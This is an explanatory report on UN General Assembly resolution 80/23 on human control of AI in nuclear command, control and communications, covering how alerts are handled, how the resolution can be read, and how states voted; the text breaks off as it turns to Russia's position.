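# Human control of nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence: the UN commitments, what they mean and whether they can be verified

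## How nuclear command systems work and where AI enters them

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, people, procedures, computers and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and carry out or withhold the order. Software has run parts of it since the Cold War, and armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, including those that use AI.

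A president may hold the sole power to order a nuclear launch but know of an incoming attack only through what software displays, and have minutes to choose among options that software helped to prepare. Whether that counts as human control depends on where in the command system the software is used and what kind of software it is.

A General Assembly resolution is a text that the UN's 193 member states adopt, with one vote each. Under the UN Charter, resolutions on matters outside the UN's internal business are normally recommendations, which do not bind even the states that voted for them. A resolution can still set a standard that governments cite against one another.

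### The always/never requirement and who gives the order

US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, explains the distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The work has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision has been made. The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan adds that a far larger number of ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so.

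Nuclear command systems must ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use, and that nobody can ever use them without a valid order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which grew out of a workshop with thirty nuclear and AI specialists, calls this the "always/never" mission. Spare radio links, short procedures and crews on alert help ensure that valid orders are carried out. Locks, codes and two-person rules help prevent unauthorized use, but each could also stop a valid order from getting through.

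The same conflict arises in software. A program that judges whether a patch of heat is a missile uses a threshold. A low threshold catches nearly every real launch but also causes many false alarms, and raising it reduces the false alarms but makes the program more likely to miss a real attack. A better sensor or program can reduce both errors at once, but someone still has to decide which error is worse.

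In the United States, the proper authority is the President, who alone can order nuclear use or call it off and needs no one else's agreement. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, from October 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Correll, then the nominee to lead US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of nuclear operations, whether the President should be the sole authority. He answered only "yes."

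Russia's president holds the equivalent power, though the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have terminals linked to the command system, and outside analysts disagree about whether one of them must also agree. In China the authority lies with the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, but how the Commission would reach such a decision is not public. The French president and the British prime minister decide for their own countries. The prime minister also writes sealed letters to the submarine commanders in case no government survives to give an order. India and Pakistan have civilian-led councils under their prime ministers, and North Korean law gives the power to Kim Jong Un. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

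### Three kinds of software

Much of the argument about "AI in nuclear command" goes wrong because the phrase covers three very different sorts of program.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as triggering a particular alarm in response to a particular reading. NC3 has relied on it for decades, and the Soviet Union took it as far as Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for passing on launch orders if the leadership was dead. Engineers can read and test each rule, but a large enough set of rules will still behave in ways they don't expect. The Federation of American Scientists counts such programs as "classic AI", though many people would just call them software.

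In machine learning, engineers show a program many correctly labeled sensor readings, and it adjusts itself until its own labels mostly match. Nobody writes down the rule it ends up with, which is why the Federation of American Scientists worries about two failures in particular. An opponent can fool such a program with changes to its input too small for a person to notice, and its accuracy can drop when conditions no longer resemble the examples. In NC3, such a program would typically sort readings, for instance into missile or not missile.

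Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, so in a command post they could summarise reports, answer questions or suggest courses of action. In September 2025 Shanahan judged them too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since then, so his criticism of their brittleness is dated. The improvement does not resolve his concern about opacity, because a reader under time pressure may be unable to tell what a fluent summary left out.

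### One alert, step by step

Suppose that American satellites detect hot plumes rising from the North Pacific. This example uses the American system because the United States publishes more about its system than the other nuclear-armed states do. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one launched from a submarine offshore can take less than half that time. Shanahan notes that leaders in a slow crisis might have days or weeks to decide, but the fast case strains human control most. At each step of the response, some uses of AI are documented as already in use, some are planned, and many are analysts' conjecture about what could be done.

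The first step is detection. Infrared sensors on the satellites register the heat of the rocket motors, and computers on the ground turn the readings into tracks. *Sense, Make Sense, Win* (Sodders) describes the newest of these ground systems, FORGE, which takes in data from the current warning satellites, some of a type first launched in the 1970s, and is meant to handle far more satellites in lower orbits later. According to one of its managers, the older system was never meant for so much data. Space Operations Command accepted FORGE's data-processing software for use at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado on 23 September 2025. Automation at this step is therefore publicly documented, but neither Sodders nor Space Operations Command mentions machine learning. The nearest public example, which counts as planned, comes from *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), which reports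 that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks.

Someone must then assess the track, which could come from a test, a satellite launch or a faulty sensor. Past false alarms have had similarly mundane causes. Several commands share the job. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's questions to Correll, US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses the data, while STRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, warns of an attack on North America. Crews check the satellite's detection against ground radar. Agahi describes the current process as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data, and the Federation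 of American Scientists reports that "classic AI" already fuses data from several command centres. Fixed-rule fusion is therefore in use, according to well-placed specialists rather than a published government inventory.

More AI is planned for assessment than for any later step. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to submit proposals by 24 September 2026 for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The tool would merge live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats, and would show new data within five seconds, ideally two. DIU wants confidence scores and a record of where each piece of data came from. It also wants outputs that both people and machines can use, so that the tool can work with an analyst in the loop, with a human only supervising, or with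 full automation. The call covers space and missile threats in general and is not a plan to automate nuclear warning, but the tool's users would be looking at many of the same objects as nuclear warning crews.

Other uses at this step are speculative. Agahi suggests that a program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual patterns that indicate a broken sensor. She adds that a program may be good at recognising a launch but unable to interpret the political situation, which an officer would use to judge whether the launch is a threat.

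If the warning appears credible, duty officers bring the President and senior advisers into a secure conference. The officers report what the sensors show and how sure they are, and military commanders explain the options. A language model could summarize incoming reports for the participants or draft the briefing. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists could not tell from public reporting whether NC3 contained any generative AI, so the use of such AI in the conference remains conjecture.

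Shanahan thinks the more immediate route is indirect. An analyst in an office with no nuclear role could use a chatbot to help write an assessment, a second office could draw on that assessment, and the conclusion could reach the conference with no sign that AI was used. Generative AI is already widely used at the Pentagon, whose GenAI.mil platform has nearly two million users, according to *Stratcom Commander*, a 2026 GovCIO Media news page. It is not known whether AI-assisted work has ever reached a nuclear briefing this way. To make such use visible, Shanahan wants commanders to require disclosure of any generative AI behind an assessment that supports nuclear options.

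The decision belongs to the President, who can choose an option, wait or refuse. AI could rank the options, simulate their consequences or predict how the other side would respond. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses. They were particularly concerned about predicting an adversary's behaviour, because reliable data are scarce. Some hoped that faster analysis would give the President more time to think. Others expected it to leave less time, because faster answers would encourage faster decisions on both sides. No trial has settled that disagreement, and workshop participants also pointed out that changes of doctrine might provide the same extra time without AI.

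The next step is authentication, in which the President reads out a code from a card kept close at hand and an officer at the Pentagon or a backup command post checks it. The check proves who is speaking. The officer does not review whether the order is wise or whether the information behind it is sound. These codes are fixed-rule technology. Workshop participants thought AI might one day help to verify identities and signals, but this is conjecture. Generative AI matters more at this step as a weapon for an opponent, and Shanahan warns of fake audio or video of leaders during a crisis. A code protects the order itself against an imitated voice, but it cannot authenticate the news and intelligence that the President received beforehand.

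The command post turns the order into a short coded message and sends it to missile crews, submarines and bombers over several separate channels, so that the message can still get through if one fails. According to the Federation of American Scientists, General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, was interested in AI for secure communications. The federation's workshop also raised the idea of using AI to keep links working when an enemy is trying to cut them. This interest does not mean that such a system is in use. In the workshop's view, much of the US network is too old to run modern AI, which leaves time to settle what should be allowed before the replacements arrive.

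Execution is the last step. Crews check the message against codes that they keep locked away, and at least two people must act together to launch. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Neither Shanahan nor the Federation of American Scientists reports any use of AI in this step, and US law discourages it. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions. Both examples concern execution, and the act's policy statement gives no comparable example for warning, assessment or the briefing, the steps where AI is most advanced.

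### Planning, maintenance and what STRATCOM has said

Two of the five functions, maintaining the forces and planning, go on every day, even when there is no alert. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* reported that the service wants a single AI interface over some sixty disconnected systems that hold maintenance data for the Minuteman III missile. This planned use is among the least risky for AI near nuclear weapons, and specialists at the 2025 workshop broadly agreed that maintenance carries little risk and might benefit from AI. AI in planning deserves more suspicion, because the options that commanders read to the President in a crisis come from plans that staff wrote months or years before. A skewed estimate that enters one of those plans will still be there when the President has ten minutes to decide.

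STRATCOM's account of its AI has changed. In March 2025 Cotton told senators that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to enable and accelerate decision-making, and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. In the NC3 section of his written answers that October, Correll promised to explore "all possible technologies" but did not mention AI. By March 2026 the command was describing AI as already in use. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander as saying that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data. At a conference in Tampa the same year, GovCIO Media reported, Correll said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, but that it can flag signs of change well before an analyst would and supply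 decision-support and wargaming tools. He also said that the United States is not yet where it needs to be in putting new technology into service.

These statements are official and recent but vague. NC3 is one of STRATCOM's six assigned responsibilities, which also include conventional global strike and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum. "Integral to the mission" could describe a tool that sorts radio signals for electronic warfare as easily as one that handles nuclear warnings, because the statement names no system or step of the alert.

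That vagueness helps to explain why experts contradict each other. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported that AI was already in parts of NC3, mainly early warning and signals processing, and that the US military had used narrow AI tools there for years. They disagree partly because the Federation counts fixed-rule programs as AI, while Shanahan is thinking of newer systems, and partly because they differ on where NC3 ends. Shanahan treats intelligence sensors and conventional networks as adjacent to NC3 but outside it, and expects that AI will almost certainly spread through them. The Federation's account fits the record better for early warning, provided that "AI" there means mostly older and narrower tools. Shanahan's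 claim still holds for the steps from authentication onward.

There is much less evidence about the other nuclear-armed states. Chinese military thinking favours "intelligent" warfare under a more centralised command, but the two academic experts on China who spoke at the Federation's workshop had little public information to go on. China and the United States each assume that the other is pursuing AI in nuclear systems. Such assumptions can do damage whether or not they are true, because a government that believes its rival has linked launch to early warning has a reason to move faster itself.

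Daryl Kimball, who leads the Arms Control Association, is not much reassured by the promise that people will make the key decisions. AI lets staff process more information faster, and he argues that this speed can erode human oversight of both the plans and the decisions based on them.

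## What General Assembly resolution 80/23 demands

Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is two pages long. It has a nine-paragraph preamble, in which the member states give their reasons, and four numbered paragraphs containing the requests. In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of NC3. In paragraph 2 it "urges" the nuclear-weapon States to publish doctrines to that effect. In paragraph 3 it calls for common understandings and for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as declarations, that reduce suspicion without proving compliance. In paragraph 4 it puts the subject on the agenda of its next annual session.

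Paragraph 1 covers far more than whether a human makes the decision to launch. Only one clause, in paragraph 2, deals directly with that decision, and it is so loosely worded that it may not cover all of it.

### Mexico's draft

Mexico led the work on the resolution. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported in October 2025 that Mexico had introduced the text in the First Committee, where states negotiate and first vote on resolutions on weapons. The group, which rejects nuclear deterrence, wrote approvingly of the draft and expected catastrophe if AI brought hallucinations (confident but false outputs), opaque decision-making and extra speed into nuclear command.

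According to the UN General Assembly's record of the draft, dated 16 October 2025, its sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. Ten more countries added their names: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sixteen belongs to NATO or has nuclear weapons, so none runs the kind of command system the resolution covers. Nine are in Latin America and the Caribbean, a region that a treaty has kept free of nuclear weapons since the 1960s. The six original sponsors are all parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons. Two of them, Kazakhstan and Kiribati, have former nuclear test sites on their territory.

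The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The UN press release on the final vote identifies the draft as L.56, the symbol it carried on 16 October. The UN adds "Rev.1" to the symbol when sponsors formally submit a changed text, so most of the bargaining over the wording probably took place before 16 October, in informal consultations, which leave no official record.

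The final text does contain what look like concessions. Paragraph 2 asks governments to share information "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security", qualifiers that states seeking to abolish nuclear weapons are unlikely to have wanted themselves. If the sponsors hoped to win over the nuclear powers with this wording, they failed. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that every state with nuclear weapons either opposed the resolution or abstained.

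### The dangers named in the preamble

The preamble starts from the position that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody will use them. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears four times in the resolution's two pages. It addresses the sponsors' obvious worry that demanding human control of nuclear weapons could suggest the weapons are acceptable as long as humans control them. For the same reason, the preamble also states that measures to reduce nuclear risk are no substitute for disarmament.

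One of the two preamble paragraphs on risk concerns decision-making. It warns that if AI drives decisions in NC3, people may lose some control and oversight, and leaders may get a distorted picture of events and have less time to act or respond. This could lead to "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons". The resolution does not define those three adjectives. Many specialists worry most about a president ordering a strike because of a false warning, which does not fit the terms neatly, since the president authorizes and intends the strike but acts on a mistaken belief. The preamble covers this case only if "unintended" is read loosely.

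The other paragraph lists technical risks. AI systems can malfunction or produce hallucinations and other misleading outputs, and opponents can exploit them or break into them. These faults vary with the kind of software. Hallucination is mainly a problem of language models, while a program that sorts sensor readings is more likely to put one in the wrong category. The preamble groups these faults together, which is reasonable in a political text but gives engineers little guidance about which systems to worry about.

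This paragraph of the preamble refers, oddly, to "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design". Automation bias normally means a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, so it affects the officer reading the screen rather than the data or the design. The resolution doesn't mention this tendency anywhere else, although it is one of the main reasons why a human's presence might fail to provide control.

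The preamble also mentions AI's potential to help with the verification and transparency of disarmament, and encourages research on this. It mentions no benefit to the armed forces that run nuclear weapons, such as better warning. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports on a forum in New York on 29 November 2026 at which Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission, did, however, accept that AI could improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately. His main warning was still about speed, which he thought could leave too little time for deliberation and de-escalation. He also raised a difficulty that the resolution does not mention, which is that governments in a crisis already have to interpret each other's intentions, and with AI they also have to keep track of how complicated technical systems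 are behaving, when the outputs depend on the data and the context.

### Paragraph 1: control of what?

In paragraph 1, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". "Demands" is about the strongest verb the Assembly uses, but it is no more legally binding than "urges".

Paragraph 1 requires human control of the systems, not only of the decision they serve. US doctrine makes the same distinction between NC3 and NC2. The drafters could have used narrower wording, since the preamble quotes the 2024 affirmation by China and the United States of human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The preamble also gives the decision to launch as an example of the "most sensitive and critical stages", which implies that there are others. On a plain reading, then, the demand covers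 the whole of NC3, including the software that fuses warning data and the links that carry an order to the submarines. A government that promises only that a human will decide on launch would therefore meet only part of the demand.

The limits of NC3 are harder to define. The resolution does not name early warning, which American usage includes in NC3. A government with a narrower definition could argue that its warning satellites inform the command system without being part of it. Paragraph 1 probably does not cover ordinary intelligence work. A chatbot-assisted assessment from an office with no nuclear role might influence a president's decision, but few people would call that office's computers a nuclear command system.

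It is also unclear what it means to control a system, as opposed to a decision. Nuclear command networks contain a lot of equipment that routes messages or triggers alarms without anyone approving each action. If control meant approval at every step, the nuclear-armed states would have been failing the standard for decades. If it means only that people designed the equipment, watch it and can switch it off, almost any system would meet the standard, including a program that gives a president one recommendation and four minutes to accept it. The text does not specify whether the Assembly meant one of these or something in between. The resolution does not use "meaningful human control", the standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, which would at least have raised the question of how much time and information the person has.

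The General Assembly asked for "control and oversight", apparently meaning both the power to decide and the practice of watching and reviewing. It did not say who should exercise either. Oversight could mean an officer on shift watching a screen or a legislature reviewing a procurement programme.

The verb "maintained" also makes it easier for governments to do nothing. It implies that humans are in control today, so every nuclear-armed state can reply that it agrees and already complies. A gradual loss of control would be hard to show, because there is no description of the present arrangements to compare against.

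Paragraph 1 does have the advantage of being broader than paragraph 2. It applies to systems and names no countries, so it covers the systems of all nine nuclear-armed states. It would even cover equipment on an ally's territory, such as the American warning radar in Greenland, if early warning counts as part of NC3. It also covers old technology, because AI systems are only "included" among those that humans must control. The Soviet Perimeter system would fall under paragraph 1 whether or not anyone calls it AI. The drawback is that the Assembly has not told any particular government to do anything.

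### Paragraph 2: who should publish a doctrine

Paragraph 2 addresses "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so". The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That definition covers only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons.

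Paragraph 2 probably applies to only five of the nine states that have nuclear weapons. Diplomats have used "nuclear-weapon State" in the NPT sense for more than fifty years, and when they want to include all nine they usually write "nuclear-armed States" or "States possessing nuclear weapons". One could argue, though weakly, that the term has its everyday sense here and means any state with nuclear weapons, since the resolution does not cite the NPT or define the term, and India and North Korea both describe themselves that way. A wider term would have caused a different dispute, because many governments avoid any wording that might seem to recognize the other four as legitimate nuclear powers.

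The omission matters most in South Asia, where India and Pakistan are neighbours and missiles would take only minutes to arrive. Paragraph 2 probably does not address India, but India has taken up the subject anyway. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, compares the resolution with a statement that India made in 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and finds in both the conviction that human judgment has to remain at the core of nuclear decisions. Although the statement is not a doctrine, India has thus done some of what paragraph 2 calls for, in the kind of forum intended.

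It is also unclear which of the five have "done so" already. The preamble takes note of the joint affirmation by China and the United States and of the policy that Britain and France share, but mentions nothing comparable from Russia. This could be read to mean that only Russia still has to act. A strict reader would add China and the United States, because the Assembly wants "national policies and doctrines" that cover command, control and communications as a whole, and their affirmation is an agreement between two presidents that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

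The doctrines are supposed to affirm human control and "operationalize" it. The second verb is the most demanding in the resolution. A government can affirm a principle in one sentence, but to operationalize it, the government has to decide which tasks AI may perform, who must approve AI's output, what the crew does when it conflicts with the radar, and how to test all this before a crisis.

### When does a machine "initiate" a decision?

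Under paragraph 2, the doctrines should also make clear that command systems that include AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This is the only phrase in the resolution that forbids a particular kind of machine behaviour. The verb "initiate" is unusual here, because people normally speak of making a decision or carrying it out. To initiate a decision could mean to make it, or only to start the process that leads to it.

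On any reading, the resolution rules out an AI system that can fire missiles without human approval. It is less clear about a program that detects hot plumes over the ocean, classifies them as missiles and sets off the alarm that brings the president into a conference. In a literal sense, the program has initiated a decision, because the president would not be in the conference without the alarm. But automatic alarms did this long before machine learning. The drafters probably did not mean to keep AI out of early warning altogether, since they could have said so far more plainly.

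A system that recommends a launch falls between these cases. If an officer asks a program to rank the president's options and it puts a nuclear strike first, the officer began the process and the president will finish it. The program has not acted autonomously in any useful sense, and paragraph 2 seems to permit its use. If the program instead monitors warning data continuously and proposes a strike that nobody asked about, it has arguably initiated a decision, even though it cannot complete one. A government that wanted such a tool would reply that a recommendation is only information, and that a decision begins when a person with authority takes it up. The text does not rule this out. On that reading, the clause forbids only a machine that launches by itself, which no nuclear-armed state says it wants.

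The resolution would still partly cover a system that only makes recommendations. Paragraph 2 also requires that AI-enabled systems "remain subject to human control and oversight", and the concern in the preamble about distorted decisions fits the danger of a bad recommendation fairly well. But the preamble imposes no obligations, and the Assembly did not define "human control".

Paragraph 2 was also not written with missed attacks in mind. Some programs are meant to remove false missile tracks before a person sees them. If one of them wrongly discards a real attack, it has not initiated anything, but it has prevented a decision that a human would otherwise have faced. Banning these filters would not obviously make anyone safer, since they could also spare a president from a false alarm. Operators would need a rule about when a person checks the discarded tracks, which would belong in the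 "operationalizing" part of a doctrine.

Paragraph 2, unlike paragraph 1, depends on what counts as AI. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, treats AI in its 2026 yearbook as a catch-all term for techniques that let computers solve complex problems that once required human thought. A definition that wide could cover some of the old fixed-rule programs in NC3. A defence ministry could equally reserve the term for machine learning and declare that a rule-based launch system contains no AI. Perimeter would then fall outside the ban on machines that initiate decisions, even though few existing systems have come closer to doing so. The ministry could also argue that whoever switched such a system on had already made the decision.

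### "Without prejudice to national security"

Paragraph 2 ends with a request that the nuclear-weapon States tell "relevant forums" about their measures and how they implement them. The words "without prejudice to national security" come immediately before "to voluntarily inform", so grammatically they qualify only the sharing of information. A state cannot use them to excuse having no doctrine or letting a machine initiate a nuclear decision.

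In practice, the exemption covers most of what an outsider would want to know. Governments keep the details of nuclear command closely secret, often for good reason, since a description of how a warning program handles doubtful tracks would help an enemy deceive it. Each government also judges for itself what its security requires. It could publish a two-sentence doctrine, decline to discuss "implementation mechanisms", and still have done everything that paragraph 2 asks. The request would be voluntary even without the exemption, because the paragraph only urges and the resolution is not binding, and one such qualifier would have been enough to protect real secrets.

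The drafters' exemption still has some merit, because without it a nuclear-armed state could have dismissed the whole paragraph as a demand for its war plans. Under the exemption, a government can at least take the modest, low-risk step of publishing its doctrine and saying in general terms who is responsible for applying it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation (ORF), seems right to call the resolution a cautious move towards risk reduction, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

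### The follow-up in 2026

Paragraph 3 gives the work of filling these gaps to existing institutions, namely the UN's "disarmament machinery" (which includes the First Committee and the Conference on Disarmament), meetings of treaty parties and regional forums. States should use these bodies, within their present mandates, to develop "common understandings", which implies that states do not yet share any. The Assembly did not order a negotiation, set a deadline, create a group of experts or ask the Secretary-General for a report. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since 1996.

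The most promising venue on paper was the NPT Review Conference in the spring of 2026. The five states that paragraph 2 addresses are all parties to that treaty, as are all sixteen sponsors of the resolution. But these conferences traditionally adopt their final documents by consensus, which lets any one government block an agreement. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in late November, finds the parties still divided over all three parts of the treaty's basic bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Governments that cannot agree on whether the five are keeping their promise to disarm are poorly placed to agree on how the five should run their weapons in the meantime.

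A separate UN process deals with military AI in general. At the same meeting in December 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which proposed a consultation on the risks and opportunities of using AI for targeting and military decisions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held it in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices, and both states and non-governmental organizations took part. Participants had a 2025 report by the Secretary-General to discuss, and the organizers encouraged them to suggest next steps for the Assembly in the autumn.

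Much of this bears on nuclear command, because the programs that support conventional targeting may resemble those that support nuclear planning, and sometimes share data with them. But the meeting was an "informal exchange", so states could air ideas without committing to them. The United States did not attend, which was a particular loss for the nuclear question because it publishes much more about its command system than any other country does.

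As paragraph 4 required, the subject was on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. Any state can submit a new draft under that agenda item, but none has to, and the annual cycle often produces a resolution with only a few words changed. States that want a stronger text have to weigh the benefit of clearer terms against the votes they might lose. The principle of human control has more support when nuclear weapons are not the subject. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for new international law to guarantee human control over the use of force. Its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports support from 45 more states than voted for resolution 80/23.

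On 4 December 2026, at the end of the first conference to review the TPNW, its parties issued a declaration that was the year's clearest statement on the subject. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Lederer, Associated Press, 2026) reports that they warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could raise the risks of nuclear weapons, and called on all nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control. The declaration names early warning, which the General Assembly's text does not, and addresses all nine states with the weapons, while paragraph 2 probably reaches five. It also covers new technologies other than AI.

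The treaty has 75 parties, and another 26 signatories and 46 observers came to the conference, so about three-quarters of the UN's members were represented. The observers did not have to endorse the declaration, and many governments that accept its point about AI would object to the rest. According to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the parties condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called on every other country to join the treaty. A NATO government could easily support human control of nuclear weapons, but it could not sign a declaration that includes those statements.

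All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Lederer reports that Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that it had influenced them anyway. Parke cited Britain, which had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France, which had widened its compensation for people harmed by its own. Both steps concern explosions from decades ago, and neither government had to reveal or change anything about how it commands its weapons now.

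## Why the nuclear-armed states did not support the resolution

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against resolution 80/23 and the other three abstained. Yet five of the nine (France, India, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States) told the same committee that humans would stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine explained their votes on the resolution in short speeches. The other two, Israel and North Korea, explained their votes on other nuclear drafts but did not mention this one.

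### The votes

The First Committee passed the nuclear resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, at its 22nd meeting on 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives the date and the roll-calls. The Arms Control Association gives the date as 6 November. The committee also met that day and may have voted then on the wider resolution on military AI, which the association covers in the same article.

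The full Assembly voted 118 to 9 for the resolution on 1 December, with the same number of abstentions as in the First Committee, according to the UN General Assembly's record. The two counts are easy to confuse. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), for example, prints the Assembly's figures under the heading "First Committee Resolution", next to the draft's date of 16 October.

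According to a United Nations press release, nine states voted against the resolution in the Assembly: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but the Central African Republic, which is not listed in the committee's voting record, had also voted no in the committee. China, India and Pakistan abstained in the committee. They presumably abstained again in December, since they are not among the nine opponents and Mennesson and Harjani found that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

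The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. It kept the preamble's paragraph on technical risks by 94 votes to 8 with 47 abstentions, and paragraph 4, which puts the subject on the next session's agenda, by 101 to 7 with 43 abstentions. The nuclear-armed states voted as follows in the committee:

| State | Technical risks | Next year's agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
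| France | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | Against | Against |

Pakistan's recorded vote on paragraph 4 is in doubt. The official list has it abstaining, but its delegate said that Pakistan had voted in favour, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). The list is more reliable on how Pakistan voted, although the speech is better evidence of what it meant to do.

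Delegations did not vote separately on paragraph 1, which demands human control, or on paragraph 2, which asks for published doctrines, so it would be wrong to say that the nuclear powers voted against human control as such. But any delegation could have requested a separate vote, as India did that day on several paragraphs of another draft. No nuclear-armed state used this easy way to record that it supported paragraph 1 and objected only to the rest.

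Most of the abstentions came from countries that rely on another country's nuclear weapons. All 29 NATO members without their own arsenals abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. The wider resolution on military AI met far less resistance, with five votes against and five abstentions, so these allies' difficulty was evidently with this text or its nuclear subject rather than with the UN discussing military AI in general.

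### The missing benefits

France delivered a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only one of the statement's three sentences on the resolution gives a reason, that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications.

That complaint justifies withholding support only if two premises are true. One is that AI can make nuclear command safer, for instance by helping a crew recognize a false alarm. The other is that a resolution that dwells on the dangers will discourage governments from using AI in ways that would have made war less likely. India came closer than the three allies to stating both premises when it told the committee that AI could improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatize a whole technology.

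The premise about safety is plausible, though no public evidence settles it. The premise about discouragement is much weaker. The resolution does not ban AI from NC3, and paragraph 1 assumes that some systems will contain it. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* criticized the draft because its language does not necessarily rule out putting AI into nuclear command. A person can stay in control while AI improves sensors, speeds up translation or provides a second assessment of a doubtful track. Paragraph 1 excludes only the benefit a state might gain by removing that person, and none of the three states says it wants that.

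The complaint about balance is fair. The preamble mentions only one benefit of AI, in verifying disarmament, which is unlikely to satisfy a government interested in better warning of attack. But the complaint doesn't explain a vote against the resolution, since Australia made it too and voted yes, and Japan gave the same reason for abstaining.

The objection that the resolution neglected the benefits of AI explains the vote on paragraph 4 even less. That paragraph only schedules another discussion and contains no claims about AI. A government with that objection could have raised it in that discussion the following year. France, Britain and the United States voted against the paragraph anyway, so they must have had a further reason that they did not give in their joint explanation.

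### Russia's case for waiting

Russia spoke on 30 October, the day before the vote, and urged other delegations to join it in voting no. Its speech, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), gives a fuller argument than the joint explanation.

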